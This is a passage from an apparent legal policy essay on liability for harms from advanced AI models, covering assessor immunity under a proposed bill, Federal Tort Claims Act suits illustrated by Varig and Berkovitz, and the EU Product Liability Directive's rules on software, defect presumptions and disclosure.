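Some immunity is easy to defend, because an assessor might earn a few million dollars from a review and then face claims for billions, a risk no sensible firm or insurer would accept. But near-total immunity removes one of the few pressures to be careful on assessors whose clients choose and pay them. Bullock argued that under Illinois's audit law, only the uncertain prospect of a later lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The House bill would replace that prospect with the threat of losing a license. A cap on damages, with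 compulsory insurance up to the cap, would protect assessors from ruin and still make carelessness expensive.

The immunity covers only licensed IVOs. Auditors who check whether large developers follow their own frameworks get no immunity under Section 4, although their work carries less legal risk.

### Suing the government

Victims might also blame the officials who tested the model and missed the danger. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not for punitive damages. The Act excludes claims based on "discretionary" functions, meaning decisions that involve policy judgment.

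*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire that apparently began in a lavatory waste bin, brought down a Boeing 707 and killed more than 120 people. The government had certified the aircraft even though the bin did not meet federal fire safety standards. The Supreme Court rejected the claims against the government because the FAA's decision to spot-check manufacturers' work with a limited number of inspectors was a matter of policy.

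In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), by contrast, the Court allowed a suit against the government to continue. A two-month-old baby had contracted polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Court reasoned that officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step.

CAISI's current work is much closer to *Varig*. It tests models under voluntary agreements, no statute prescribes its methods, and it does not license anything. The FRONTIER Act says the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so a decision not to issue one would almost certainly count as discretionary. The government would be more exposed to liability for licensing IVOs. The bill requires regulations that list the findings officials must make before licensing an IVO. If officials granted a license without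 making those findings, victims could rely on *Berkovitz*, but they would still have to show that a private person would be liable for similar carelessness under state law.

If Congress made detailed test procedures compulsory, government tests would be more reliable, and victims would have a claim when officials skipped a step. But officials would also be less able to change an outdated test, and an agency might be tempted to protect itself by delaying models it had no good reason to hold.

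### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is more favorable to victims than US law in most respects. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts will not need to repeat the American argument over whether chatbots are products. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is less clear whether that exclusion would cover an open-weight model from a large company, because the company may release it to support a paid business.

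Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove negligence. Under Article 7, a court deciding whether a product was defective considers safety requirements and any recall or "other relevant intervention" by an authority. If the European Commission had restricted the pathogen model under the AI Act, the restriction would count against the developer but would not by itself prove a defect. A poor test result that led to no official action would be ordinary evidence.

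A breach of safety rules has a stronger effect because, under Article 10, courts presume a product is defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the victim suffered. Victims could argue that the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk is such a requirement. That reading is plausible, but no court has had the chance to consider it.

The directive also lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets, once victims have presented a plausible claim. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causation if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right. The developer can rebut each presumption.

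In the outbreak scenario, a developer that released its model after an adverse test would have to disclose the report and explain it. A developer that had never tested its model might have broken the AI Act's duty to evaluate, which could trigger a presumption that the model was defective. A clean test would help a developer argue in its defense that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but a single clean result would not be enough if a better test existed. Member states may also limit this defense.

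Two other rules would help these victims. Under Article 13, a developer remains just as liable when a third party, such as the attacker, also contributed to the damage. Under Article 15, a developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to injured people. However, the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover property used exclusively for work, so a European hospital with ruined computers would need another legal basis for its claim. The directive also provides no punitive damages.
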